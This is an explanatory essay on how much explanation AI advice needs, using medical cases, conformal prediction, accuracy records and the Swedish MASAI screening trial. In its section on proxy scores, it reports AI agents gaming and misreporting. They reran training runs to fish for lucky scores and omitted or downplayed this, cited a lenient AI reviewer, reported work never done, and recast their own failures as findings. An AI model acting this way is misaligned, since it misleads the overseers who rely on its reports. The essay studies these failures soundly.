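# How much explanation AI advice should carry, given the task and the person who acts on it

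## Opaque advice and the people who act on it

Advice is opaque when the person receiving it cannot find out how it was produced, either because nobody can explain it or because the developer will not. Much of the advice that people now get from artificial intelligence (AI) is opaque. A doctor may get a suggested insulin dose, or a patient may read a chatbot's answer about two medicines, without seeing the computation behind it.

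People who receive AI advice still have to decide what to do with it, but someone else has usually already settled how much help comes with it. That may be the developer who designed the screen, the hospital that bought the software or the regulator that allowed it onto the market. Each of them has to judge how much explanation a recommendation must include before a person may act on it.

People should sometimes be able to act on advice without a full account of how it was produced, but some advice does need an explanation. Price (2017), in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, a law article on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should oversee medical algorithms, points out that ordinary medical practice already has plenty of errors and opacity, so keeping algorithms out for fear of new mistakes leaves the old ones in place. However, medical algorithms vary widely in quality, and a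 diabetic patient who receives a dose from an opaque program cannot tell whether the program is any good.

The sensible amount of explanation lies between the extremes and depends on the task and the person who will act on the advice. Two nurses gave opinions to this effect in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study with hospital staff. One saw less need for a complex explanation when software suggests a bed for a patient than when it helps to diagnose a pneumonia that could be confused with chronic lung disease. The other thought that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do.

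### When nobody can explain, and when the maker will not

Price distinguishes inherently opaque algorithms, whose developers "cannot share" how they work in practice, from deliberately opaque ones, whose developers "will not share" it. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) applies this distinction to the law on what doctors must tell patients.

Inherent opacity comes from machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from many examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Sometimes the rule is explicit, but people can't understand it. Price gives the example of a rule that patients have a higher risk of stroke if their measurements fall in a certain region of a space with a great many dimensions. At other times nobody, including the programmers, knows exactly which factors drive the output. Price compares this with recognising a duck. Most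 people can do it at a glance, but few could describe a duck precisely enough for someone who had never seen one to identify ducks reliably. A classifier built from 10,000 duck pictures doesn't provide such a description either.

Deliberate opacity is a business or administrative choice. Price reports that makers of medical software withhold information about how they developed an algorithm and about its weaknesses to protect a competitive advantage. Nondisclosure agreements can stop a hospital from telling other hospitals how the product performed on its own wards.

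Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, examine the defences that decision-makers usually offer for secrecy. One is trade secrecy. The other is "gaming", the worry that people who learn the criteria will use them to get a result they do not deserve. New York City's school officials give both reasons for not telling parents how the admissions lottery works. Cofone and Strandburg think the defences cover much less than their users claim. Gaming, for instance, becomes a serious threat only under four conditions:

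1. The system relies on loose stand-ins for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
2. People can change the features in question.
3. The change costs them little enough to be worth making.
4. The change improves their result without making them any more deserving of it.

People cannot game a criterion such as age. Secrecy can also serve the decision-maker at the public's expense by hiding bias and poor work. Cofone and Strandburg write mainly about decisions on people, such as loan applicants and job candidates. The argument that secrecy prevents gaming hardly applies to much medical advice, because a patient gains nothing from a false mammogram result.

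The distinction matters because a contract, statute or court order can end deliberate secrecy but cannot produce an explanation that does not exist.

One product often has both kinds of opacity, and the maker of an inscrutable model may still know a great deal that would help its users. Price lists what would let outsiders evaluate such a model without looking inside it: how the developers built and validated it and, perhaps most useful of all, the data they trained it on. The inscrutability can also be partly a choice, since a developer may have picked a hard-to-read model where a more readable one would have done nearly as well. Cofone and Strandburg note that the more readable option may often lose little performance.

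Price also cites the scholar Jenna Burrell, who identifies technical illiteracy as another source of opacity, in which case an explanation exists but the recipient lacks the training to understand it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that even a person competent to understand a model in principle may find that it has too many connections and weights to examine.

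Illiteracy is a fact about the person, and it affects how hard advice is to check, meaning how much time, skill and money the person needs to find out whether it is right. That difficulty doesn't depend only on whether the advice is opaque. A chatbot's statement that two medicines are safe together is opaque, yet a pharmacist can look the pair up in a minute. Most patients could not tell whether a published dosing formula gave the right dose, even though nothing in it is hidden.

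### What can come with a recommendation

For practical purposes, an explanation is anything that comes with advice and helps a person judge it. Engineers often use the word more narrowly, to mean an account of the rule that links a model's inputs to its outputs. The broader sense covers at least six kinds of information.

- Reasons are the considerations that favour the recommendation. A clinician in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study about patients with several long-term conditions, discussed the choice of an antidepressant for a patient on aspirin. The clinician wanted the software to weigh the risk of bleeding from aspirin with sertraline against the risk of weight gain or higher blood pressure.
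- Sources are the evidence on which the advice rests. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document for makers of such software, gives the example of a clinical practice guideline with its date or version.
- Inputs used are the facts about the present case that went into the output. For one program in the FDA guidance, which predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events, they are weight, smoking status, blood pressure and the result of a blood test.
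- Confidence is some measure of how likely the output is to be right. The mammography software in a Swedish trial, according to the news outlet AJMC (2026), gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and put scores on the regions it marked. Such a score works as a measure of confidence only if the radiologist also knows how often a cancer turns up at each value.
- The tested population is the group of people whose data the developers used to build and try out the model. A clinician in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* was willing to extrapolate from a model built on Dutch patients, but wanted to see those patients' characteristics first.
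- Known limits are the places where the model does badly or where nobody has tried it. The FDA guidance mentions subgroups of patients for whom an algorithm's performance is untested or highly variable.

Apart from reasons, a maker can supply nearly everything on this list, even for a model that nobody understands. The FDA guidance accordingly recommends plain-language background on a product's sources, however complex the software is and "whether or not it is proprietary".

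Reasons are also the easiest part of the advice to fake. A language model can produce fluent reasons that played no part in producing its recommendation. Readers usually cannot tell from the text alone whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output.

An AI's explanation may not reflect how it reached its advice, and how much that matters depends on what the reader wants. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that people who ask "why?" about a decision want a justification in terms of reasons, not only its causes. An engineer hunting a fault needs the cause, so an unfaithful explanation is useless. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug can still use the stated reasons, whatever went on inside the model, but only if the doctor is able to test them against the patient's record and the literature.

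### The person who acts and the person affected

Cohen opens with a patient who has prostate cancer. The physician recommends surgery over active surveillance. The physician discusses the operation, its benefits and its risks at length, but does not mention that the recommendation came from an AI system, which had analysed the patient's age, tumour size and other details in the health record.

The person who acts is whoever makes a decision based on the advice, and the person affected is whoever bears the result. In Cohen's example, the physician acts on the software's output. The patient is affected but also acts, because the patient must agree to the surgery based on what the physician says. An explanation that satisfies the physician may never reach the patient, and one written for the patient might contain too little information for the physician to catch a mistake.

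Outside medicine, too, people need different explanations depending on their role. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) considers software that decides on people's applications. A current applicant needs to know which factors counted in the decision, while a past applicant, whose records were used to build the system, needs to know what personal data it still holds. Neither explanation would be enough for the engineers who maintain the system. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure need not be all or nothing, because the people subject to a decision, the general public and commercial competitors would each use different information for different ends.

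### Four cases

The range of the problem shows in four cases.

In case A, software in a breast-screening programme gives each mammogram a risk score and marks suspicious regions for a radiologist. The radiologist looks at the same images and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

In case B, a specialist has a patient with a rare combination of diseases, and software proposes a treatment plan. The specialist knows each disease well but has seen few patients, if any, with this combination.

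In Case C, a patient who takes verapamil, a heart and blood-pressure medicine, asks a chatbot whether it is safe to add Paxlovid, an antiviral for Covid-19. No doctor or pharmacist sees the chatbot's answer before the patient decides.

In Case D, a model proposes a research programme or a public policy to an official who can adopt it but has no way to evaluate it. The results will affect other people and may take years to appear.

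Case A follows MASAI, the Swedish trial that supplied the risk scores above. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the software also sorted examinations into those that one radiologist would read and those that two would read. The advice therefore affected both how much human checking a woman's images received and what the radiologist noticed in them.

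Case B closely resembles an example in the FDA guidance, in which software drafts a treatment plan for patients with cognitive impairment. The software takes account of the patient's other illnesses, and a health professional reviews, revises and finalises the plan. In case B, the combination of illnesses is also rare.

Case C comes from Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*. Researchers asked ChatGPT whether Paxlovid interacts with verapamil, and it reported no interaction. The answer was wrong because ritonavir, one of Paxlovid's components, interferes with the body's breakdown of verapamil, and blood pressure can fall dangerously. Etkin and Joralemon write that any prescriber would recognise the danger, so the wrong answer would do little harm if a prescriber saw it. A patient does not have that protection. Under the FDA guidance, a drug-interaction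 alert for health professionals can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, while software that makes recommendations to patients falls within it.

Case D is hypothetical. The closest parallel in the literature is Cofone and Strandburg's remark that AI decision systems resemble what economists call credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge accurately even after using them. They were writing about systems that make decisions about individuals. A one-off plan for research or policy would probably be even harder to judge, because there would be no series of similar decisions to audit.

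These cases differ in how much effort it takes to check the advice and in task openness, meaning how far a task lacks a fixed set of answers and an agreed way to score them. They also differ in novelty, which is how far the case lies outside those anyone has tested the model on, and in whether the model has a track record, meaning a measured accuracy on past cases of a stated kind.

Long before AI, people had to act on advice they could not fully check, and three bodies of work address this problem. The law of product warnings determines whom a manufacturer must warn. For prescription drugs, that is generally the learned intermediary, the professional who stands between the manufacturer and the patient. The law of informed consent determines what a doctor must tell a patient. In many US states the standard is materiality, meaning whether a reasonable person would give a fact weight in deciding.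 Studies of clinical decision support, software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations, examine how people use such advice, including overreliance, which is following wrong advice that one could have rejected. All three come largely from medicine, where a trained professional is usually near the patient. The official in case D may have no such professional nearby, so this work applies to that case only by analogy.

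## How to judge how open and how new a task is

Deciding how much explanation a recommendation needs starts with knowing what kind of task it concerns. Most of that can be learned from five questions, which are a synthesis rather than an established test. Three measure how open the task is and cover the possible answers, the scoring and the outcome. The other two measure how new the task is and how much effort checking takes.

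The questions apply to one kind of recommendation at a time, not to a whole product. The same chatbot may tell one person whether two medicines interact and advise another on whether to leave a job.

### Is the set of answers fixed?

In case A, the possible answers can clearly be listed before anyone opens the image, because the radiologist either calls the woman back or does not. Case D clearly fails this test, because nobody could list every possible research programme.

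It is unclear whether choosing the treatment plan in case B is an open or a closed task. Suppose that ten drugs are relevant, and the specialist can leave each one out or give it at one of three doses. With four options per drug, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible plans. The list is finite, but nobody has assessed more than a small fraction of it, so the task is open in practice. Parts of it may still be closed, such as determining whether two of the drugs interact.

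A task can also be open when it has only a few possible answers. In a talk on delegating open-ended work, Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, gave the example of choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses. A good answer depends on the person's preferences as well as the medical facts, and someone who hears a case for each option may be unable to tell which is better.

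### Is there an agreed way to score an answer?

Stuhlmüller contrasts winning a game of Go with designing a great board game. The rules of Go determine who won, but to score the board game, people would first have to agree on what makes one great. They might say it should be fun, and perhaps help people to socialise, but someone would still have to define those qualities.

Research papers are a borderline case, because reviewers agree on the procedure but reach different verdicts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Because the conference rejects most submissions, this meant that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

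When it is unclear how open a task is, two qualified people can separately mark the same small set of answers and count how often they agree. If they often disagree, any accuracy figure for the model depends partly on who did the marking.

### When does the outcome become known, if ever?

A blood glucose reading shows within hours whether an insulin dose was too large. At the other extreme, an official who adopts one policy never sees what the rejected one would have done. Choosing which charitable causes to support, an example from Stuhlmüller, is nearly as hard to check, since results can take ten years or longer and people may still not know whether they are good.

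Breast screening falls in between. If the radiologist recalls a healthy woman, further tests usually reveal the false alarm within weeks. A missed cancer may go undetected until the patient notices a lump or attends her next screening. Early accuracy figures will therefore be higher than the final ones.

When outcomes are slow to appear, people are also tempted to measure something that appears sooner. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that this happens in science, where gains in productivity are obvious at once but real progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so people optimise for the wrong thing.

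### Is this case like the ones in the model's tests?

A woman in the Swedish screening programme whose clinic uses the same equipment as the trial is clearly similar to the cases the AI was tested on. A child is clearly a new kind of case for a dosing model that the developer tested only on adults. The clinician who was willing to extrapolate from Dutch patients, after seeing their characteristics, faced a less clear case. Nationality by itself may not matter, but differences in age, other illnesses or local treatment habits could.

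If the developer does not disclose how it tested the model, nobody outside the company can tell whether a case is new, so it is sensible to treat it as new.

A test can also resemble the real job and still differ from it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of how long a task AI can complete with 80% success. Estimates based on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) were 33 times OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from how benchmark scores are converted into task lengths, but it is too large to ignore. Similarly, a patient who describes symptoms in a hurry and leaves out half the history is a different case from a tidy exam question on the same illness.

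### Is checking an answer much cheaper than producing one?

Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes a while with pencil and paper, but checking the answer by multiplying 89 by 97 takes seconds. A national research strategy can't be checked this quickly, because an official who wanted to confirm that it was the best available would have to redo most of the planning.

People disagree about cases where the adviser knows much more than the person who acts. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, a post about using AI for AI safety research, Wentworth (2023) argues that clients who could not do a piece of thinking themselves usually can't tell when it has gone wrong, so they can't correct it. One reply objects that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a careful client can still gain from an expert's work.

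The reply applies to a pharmacist who reads the chatbot's answer about verapamil, and Wentworth's argument applies to most patients, so the question has to be about the particular person who acts on the advice. Some methods can make open-ended advice easier to check, but that doesn't help if nobody present can do the checking.

### Open tasks and new cases

A task can be open without being new, and new without being open.

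| | Closed task | Open task |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar case | Scoring a mammogram from a woman like those in the trial | Writing a week's menu for someone with type 2 diabetes |
| New case | Scoring a mammogram from a woman with breast implants, if the tests included none | Proposing a research programme in a field that did not exist when the developer tested the model |

The menu has no single right answer, and two dietitians might rank the same ten menus differently. The task can still be routine if reviewers have looked at thousands of the model's menus and found few that would do harm. The mammogram with implants is less open but newer. Everyone agrees on what a right answer is, but nobody knows how often the software gives one for women with implants.

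The two problems need different remedies. The developer can deal with the implants by collecting scans from several hundred women who have them, waiting for the outcomes and counting the errors. More cases do not help in the same way with an open task, because they are hard to score.

New cases in closed tasks are also easy to miss. The software shows a risk score from 1 to 10 for the woman with implants, as it does for everyone else.

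### Finding out that a case is new

The simplest way to judge how new a case is for an AI is to compare the patient with the patients it was tested on, one characteristic at a time. A hospital can list the age range, equipment and main illnesses covered by the developer's tests and check whether the patient's case falls outside them.

This misses unusual combinations, which make case B difficult. Suppose the developer tested its software on 10,000 patients, of whom 2% (200) had one disease and 1% (100) had another. If the diseases occur independently, only about two patients had both (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01).

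The comparison must also cover the information the software receives. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was a strong clue in past records but doesn't help a doctor who does not yet suspect an infection.

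Software can also make the comparison automatically by measuring how far a new input lies from the examples in its development data and flagging the input if the distance passes a threshold. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute. For example, an image classifier trained only on cats and dogs must divide 100% between them, so it may label a toaster a cat with high confidence.

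A flag that compares images might react to a harmless label in the corner of a scan and miss a change in how the clinic selects its patients. The threshold is also a compromise, because catching more new cases means flagging more ordinary ones. If the threshold flags 5% of ordinary cases, a clinic that sees 200 of them a day gets about ten false flags daily, and staff may stop reading them.

Another approach, called conformal prediction, is to have the software give a set of answers large enough to contain the right one in a chosen share of cases.

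Suppose that a model assigns probabilities to three diagnoses: pneumonia, a flare-up of chronic lung disease, and heart failure. The hospital wants the set to include the right diagnosis 80% of the time. It takes nine past patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed and whose records played no part in training. For each patient it computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly. In order, the nine scores are:

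0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.85

The hospital adds one to the number of patients, multiplies by the target rate and rounds up if necessary. Here, 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth smallest score, 0.60. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.60 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.40.

- If the model gives pneumonia 0.91, lung disease 0.06 and heart failure 0.03, the set contains only pneumonia.
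- If the probabilities are 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10, the set contains pneumonia and lung disease, and the doctor knows that the software has not separated them.
- If they are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the set is empty. No diagnosis fits as well as the right ones usually did, which is a hint that the case is unusual.

The 80% comes from an argument about ranks. Suppose the new patient is exchangeable with the nine earlier ones, meaning the ten were equally likely to arrive in any order. Then, ties aside, the new patient's score for the right diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The set contains the right diagnosis when that score is among the eight lowest, which happens with probability 8/10. This holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model will produce large, unhelpful sets.

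A new kind of case breaks exchangeability. Suppose the software moves to a hospital with older patients and less typical scans, where it gives the right diagnosis a probability of at least 0.40 for only half of patients. Its sets then contain the right diagnosis for 50% of patients, but the screen still shows 80%. The hospital will find out only if it keeps confirming diagnoses and counting how often the sets contain them.

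Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all patients. If the sets are right for 85% of common patients, who make up 90% of the total, and for 35% of the rest, the overall rate is still 80% (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35). The specialist in case B may be treating someone in the smaller group. Nine patients are also far too few to set the cut-off in practice, since a different nine could have given a very different one.

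Conformal prediction in this form needs past cases with confirmed correct answers. The official in case D has none, so novelty is hardest to measure when the task is also open.

### Verifiable and open-ended work

AI researchers usually divide tasks into verifiable ones, whose results can be checked easily by an agreed method, and open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Most of the measurements are of AI doing AI research, so they apply to medicine or public policy only by analogy.

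The most direct test comes from Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and work through many steps unaided. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

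The agents did all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. They did this better than the team's collaborators had predicted, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Their failures were in judgement. For example, an agent studying how to detect that a model for tabular data is facing data unlike its training data tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called a "huge leap".

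This study was small, with only two papers, and had some built-in bias because the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. However, a repeat on one question with a different model and different software produced much the same failures.

Other 2026 results agree:

- Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists at US national laboratories for unpublished research directions and for the conditions that a follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions.
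- Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis and worse at tasks that called for judgement.
- The evaluation group METR asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

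A closed task can still be too hard for the model, even when people can verify the result. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents, which succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. People can test code, so the high failure rate on the coding tasks probably reflects difficulty more than openness.

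### Evidence of progress on open-ended work

The gap may be closing. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because a recent model usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt. Narayanan accepts that AI's weaknesses in creativity and judgement could disappear soon. Kirgis and colleagues ran the agents in their main experiments on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken.

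A larger experiment gave a more favourable result. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, summarises a twelve-week study in which 936 agents wrote 936 research papers. Raters who did not know who had written each paper scored the agents' papers higher than recent human preprints for rigour and lower for novelty and significance. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, adds that most of the experiments used small language models, so that anyone could check a result by running the code. The agents therefore did better than humans in the part of research that is easiest to verify.

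The strongest opposing evidence is the pace of AI research as a whole. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises what METR found when it examined work inside Anthropic. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it. If poor judgement were a serious obstacle, we would expect to see signs of it in these findings.

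There are two reasons for caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations remain very uncertain how to interpret it. Research can also speed up while people keep the open-ended part. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its agents carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people judge which ideas and results to pursue.

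Given the gap, someone deciding about a particular piece of advice has reason to ask for evidence of how the current version of the model performs on that kind of task. A result from six months ago may understate what the model can do.

### When the score measures something else

All these findings depend on somebody's scoring. Scores for open tasks are often wrong, usually because they measure a proxy, something easy to count that stands in for what people want. Stuhlmüller's example is a social media feed that maximises people's attention instead of the value they get from it.

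Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how a proxy fails. They asked two models to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one on a numerical score. Neither made much progress, so both reran nearly identical training runs many times. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of many runs looks like an improvement. If chance moves scores by a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the true value on average. One model described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and the other model left its reruns out.

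Using a second AI as the judge doesn't remove the problem. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested sent their drafts to several AI reviewing tools. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited that verdict in their final reports, although their own reviews had never recommended acceptance. The stricter tools were right about the two papers, but both papers were bad, so a tool that rejects everything would have done equally well. A judge therefore needs testing on good answers as well as bad ones.

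Even when a computer has confirmed beyond doubt that a formal proof establishes a statement, someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Torres mentions an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication in which the theorem in the text did not match the version the computer had checked.

Total scores can also hide failures. Hong and colleagues point out that an employer would reject or send back work that meets 65% of the requirements. In one pilot experiment, a model set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models being tested.

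Welleck's conditions avoid part of this trouble because they are necessary but not meant to be sufficient. A paper that breaks any of them is inadequate, but an expert still has to read one that meets them all. Welleck also checked the papers against the agents' records, and 114 of the 135 failed, most often because they reported work the agents had never done or numbers that contradicted the records.

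The same problem arises in medicine. Suppose a developer reports that its treatment-planning software agrees with specialists' past plans 90% of the time. Agreement with what specialists usually do is a reasonable proxy for good treatment when the illness is common and the usual plan works. But there may be no usual plan for the patient in case B, and the 90% figure is almost no use in judging whether the proposed plan will help.

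## When a record of accuracy can replace an explanation

A person who cannot learn how a tool reached its advice may still be able to learn how often it has been right. Doctors have long relied on this kind of knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

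People disagree about whether a good record justifies relying on AI without an explanation. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They name two figureheads of the debate: Alex John London, who puts accuracy above explanation, and Luciano Floridi, who wants explainability to become a fifth principle of medical ethics, alongside autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm.

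### The argument from medical practice

London's argument has five steps.

1. People expect experts to explain their recommendations, and in some fields experts can. A structural engineer knows which loads and materials matter to a bridge and can calculate how a design will behave.
2. Medicine has much less causal knowledge than engineering, and doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why.
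3. When causal knowledge is incomplete, a plausible explanation can be wrong, so careful tests of results are a better guide than theory.
4. An opaque model that has passed such tests is in the same position as a drug that works for unknown reasons.
5. Doctors may therefore rely on the model for the task on which researchers tested it. Choosing a less accurate model because people can read it would harm patients.

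Medical history offers good evidence that explanations can mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to protect them. They stopped the trial early because the treated group had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group. A doctor could have found the reasons for either treatment convincing.

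The comparison between a model and a drug is more open to attack. A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen points out that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why it suits this patient. If people of the patient's age or ethnicity were missing from the trials, for instance, the doctor might decide against it. A doctor who follows an opaque model may not know which facts affected its advice. Blackman and Veerapen reply that the doctor can likewise compare the patient with the people in the model's training data. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that the developer has disclosed who those people were.

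London's conclusion also has conditions. Hospitals should use a model only for tasks on which researchers have confirmed its accuracy, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. Researchers should compare it with usual care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about, and hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards. If a model meets these conditions, hospitals know which population it was tested on and some of its limits. That information is an explanation in the broad sense, though it doesn't include reasons for each recommendation.

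Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar position through the theory of knowledge. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that people may believe an algorithm's results if they come from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff can be justified in believing a dose is right because the program is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

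They take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulation:

- Developers have compared the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Analysts have checked that the results do not depend on some arbitrary simplification in the model.
- The program and others like it have a history of successes and failures in use.
- Experts in the field have evaluated it.

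Past success is only one reason to rely on a program's advice without an explanation. A pharmacist who knows only that a dosing program was right 3,000 times has less reason to rely on it than one who also knows that the dose barely changes when a nurse rounds the patient's weight.

Durán and Jongsma do not think reliability alone justifies acting on a result. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can accept the prediction but weigh the risks of sepsis and side effects differently.

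This is a serious limit in case B. A record of accuracy can support the predictions behind the treatment plan, but the plan also depends on how much the patient would give up for a longer life.

### What a clean record proves

A tool's true error rate can be higher than the rate in its record because the record is finite. For example, a tool with no recorded errors may still have a true error rate above zero.

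Suppose that a tool has an unknown error rate p and that its errors are independent of each other. The probability that it gets n cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

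| Cases without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 0 | 100% |

The last two rows use the exact equation because the approximation fails for small numbers. After 300 cases without an error, the tool could still be wrong once in 100 cases, and after 3,000, once in 1,000. The official in case D has no precedent, so n is 0. Since (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 whatever p is, the record does not rule out any error rate. The specialist in case B is hardly better off if only two of the developer's 10,000 patients had both diseases.

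A few errors raise the upper limit quickly. A tool that made three mistakes in 300 cases has an observed error rate of 1%, but the upper limit on its true error rate is about 2.6%.

Testers can easily overstate the sample size, n. If a tester asks a chatbot the same 30 questions 100 times each, the 3,000 answers are not independent, and the effective sample size may be closer to 30.

The mix of cases matters even more. Suppose a tester checks a chatbot on 300 pairs of medicines, of which five are dangerous together, and finds no errors. A program that always answered "no interaction" would have been right on 295 of them. The patient in case C mainly needs to know how often the chatbot misses a dangerous pair. Only the five dangerous pairs help answer that, so the upper limit on the miss rate is 45%. To show that the chatbot misses fewer than about 1% of dangerous pairs, the tester needs about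 300 dangerous pairs.

A record of accuracy on 300 mammograms would be almost useless as evidence about missed cancers. In the Swedish trial, six to eight in every 1,000 women were found to have cancer within about two years, so 300 mammograms would include about two cancers.

Whether a given limit on the tool's error rate is low enough depends on how well the person would do without the tool. If doctors get 2% of such cases wrong, 150 cases without an error are just enough to suggest that the tool does no worse. The severity of the mistakes also matters, since a tool that errs half as often may still do more harm if its rare errors kill people.

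### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence for relying on an opaque tool comes from MASAI, the trial behind case A. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The software's developers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations received each risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or less, and two read each one that scored 10. The software marked suspicious regions on images that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were told to switch on the marks only after reading the images themselves. For the 1% of examinations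 with the highest risk, they were told to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

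Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, or about one extra cancer for every 700 women, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Slightly more women were called back for further tests, but the difference could be due to chance.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if this rate was no more than 20% higher than with the usual method. Gommers and colleagues found a rate 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed narrowly. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news report that gives The Lancet as its source, overstates this result by presenting the 12% as a reduction that AI achieved. The difference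 was only 11 women and could easily be chance.

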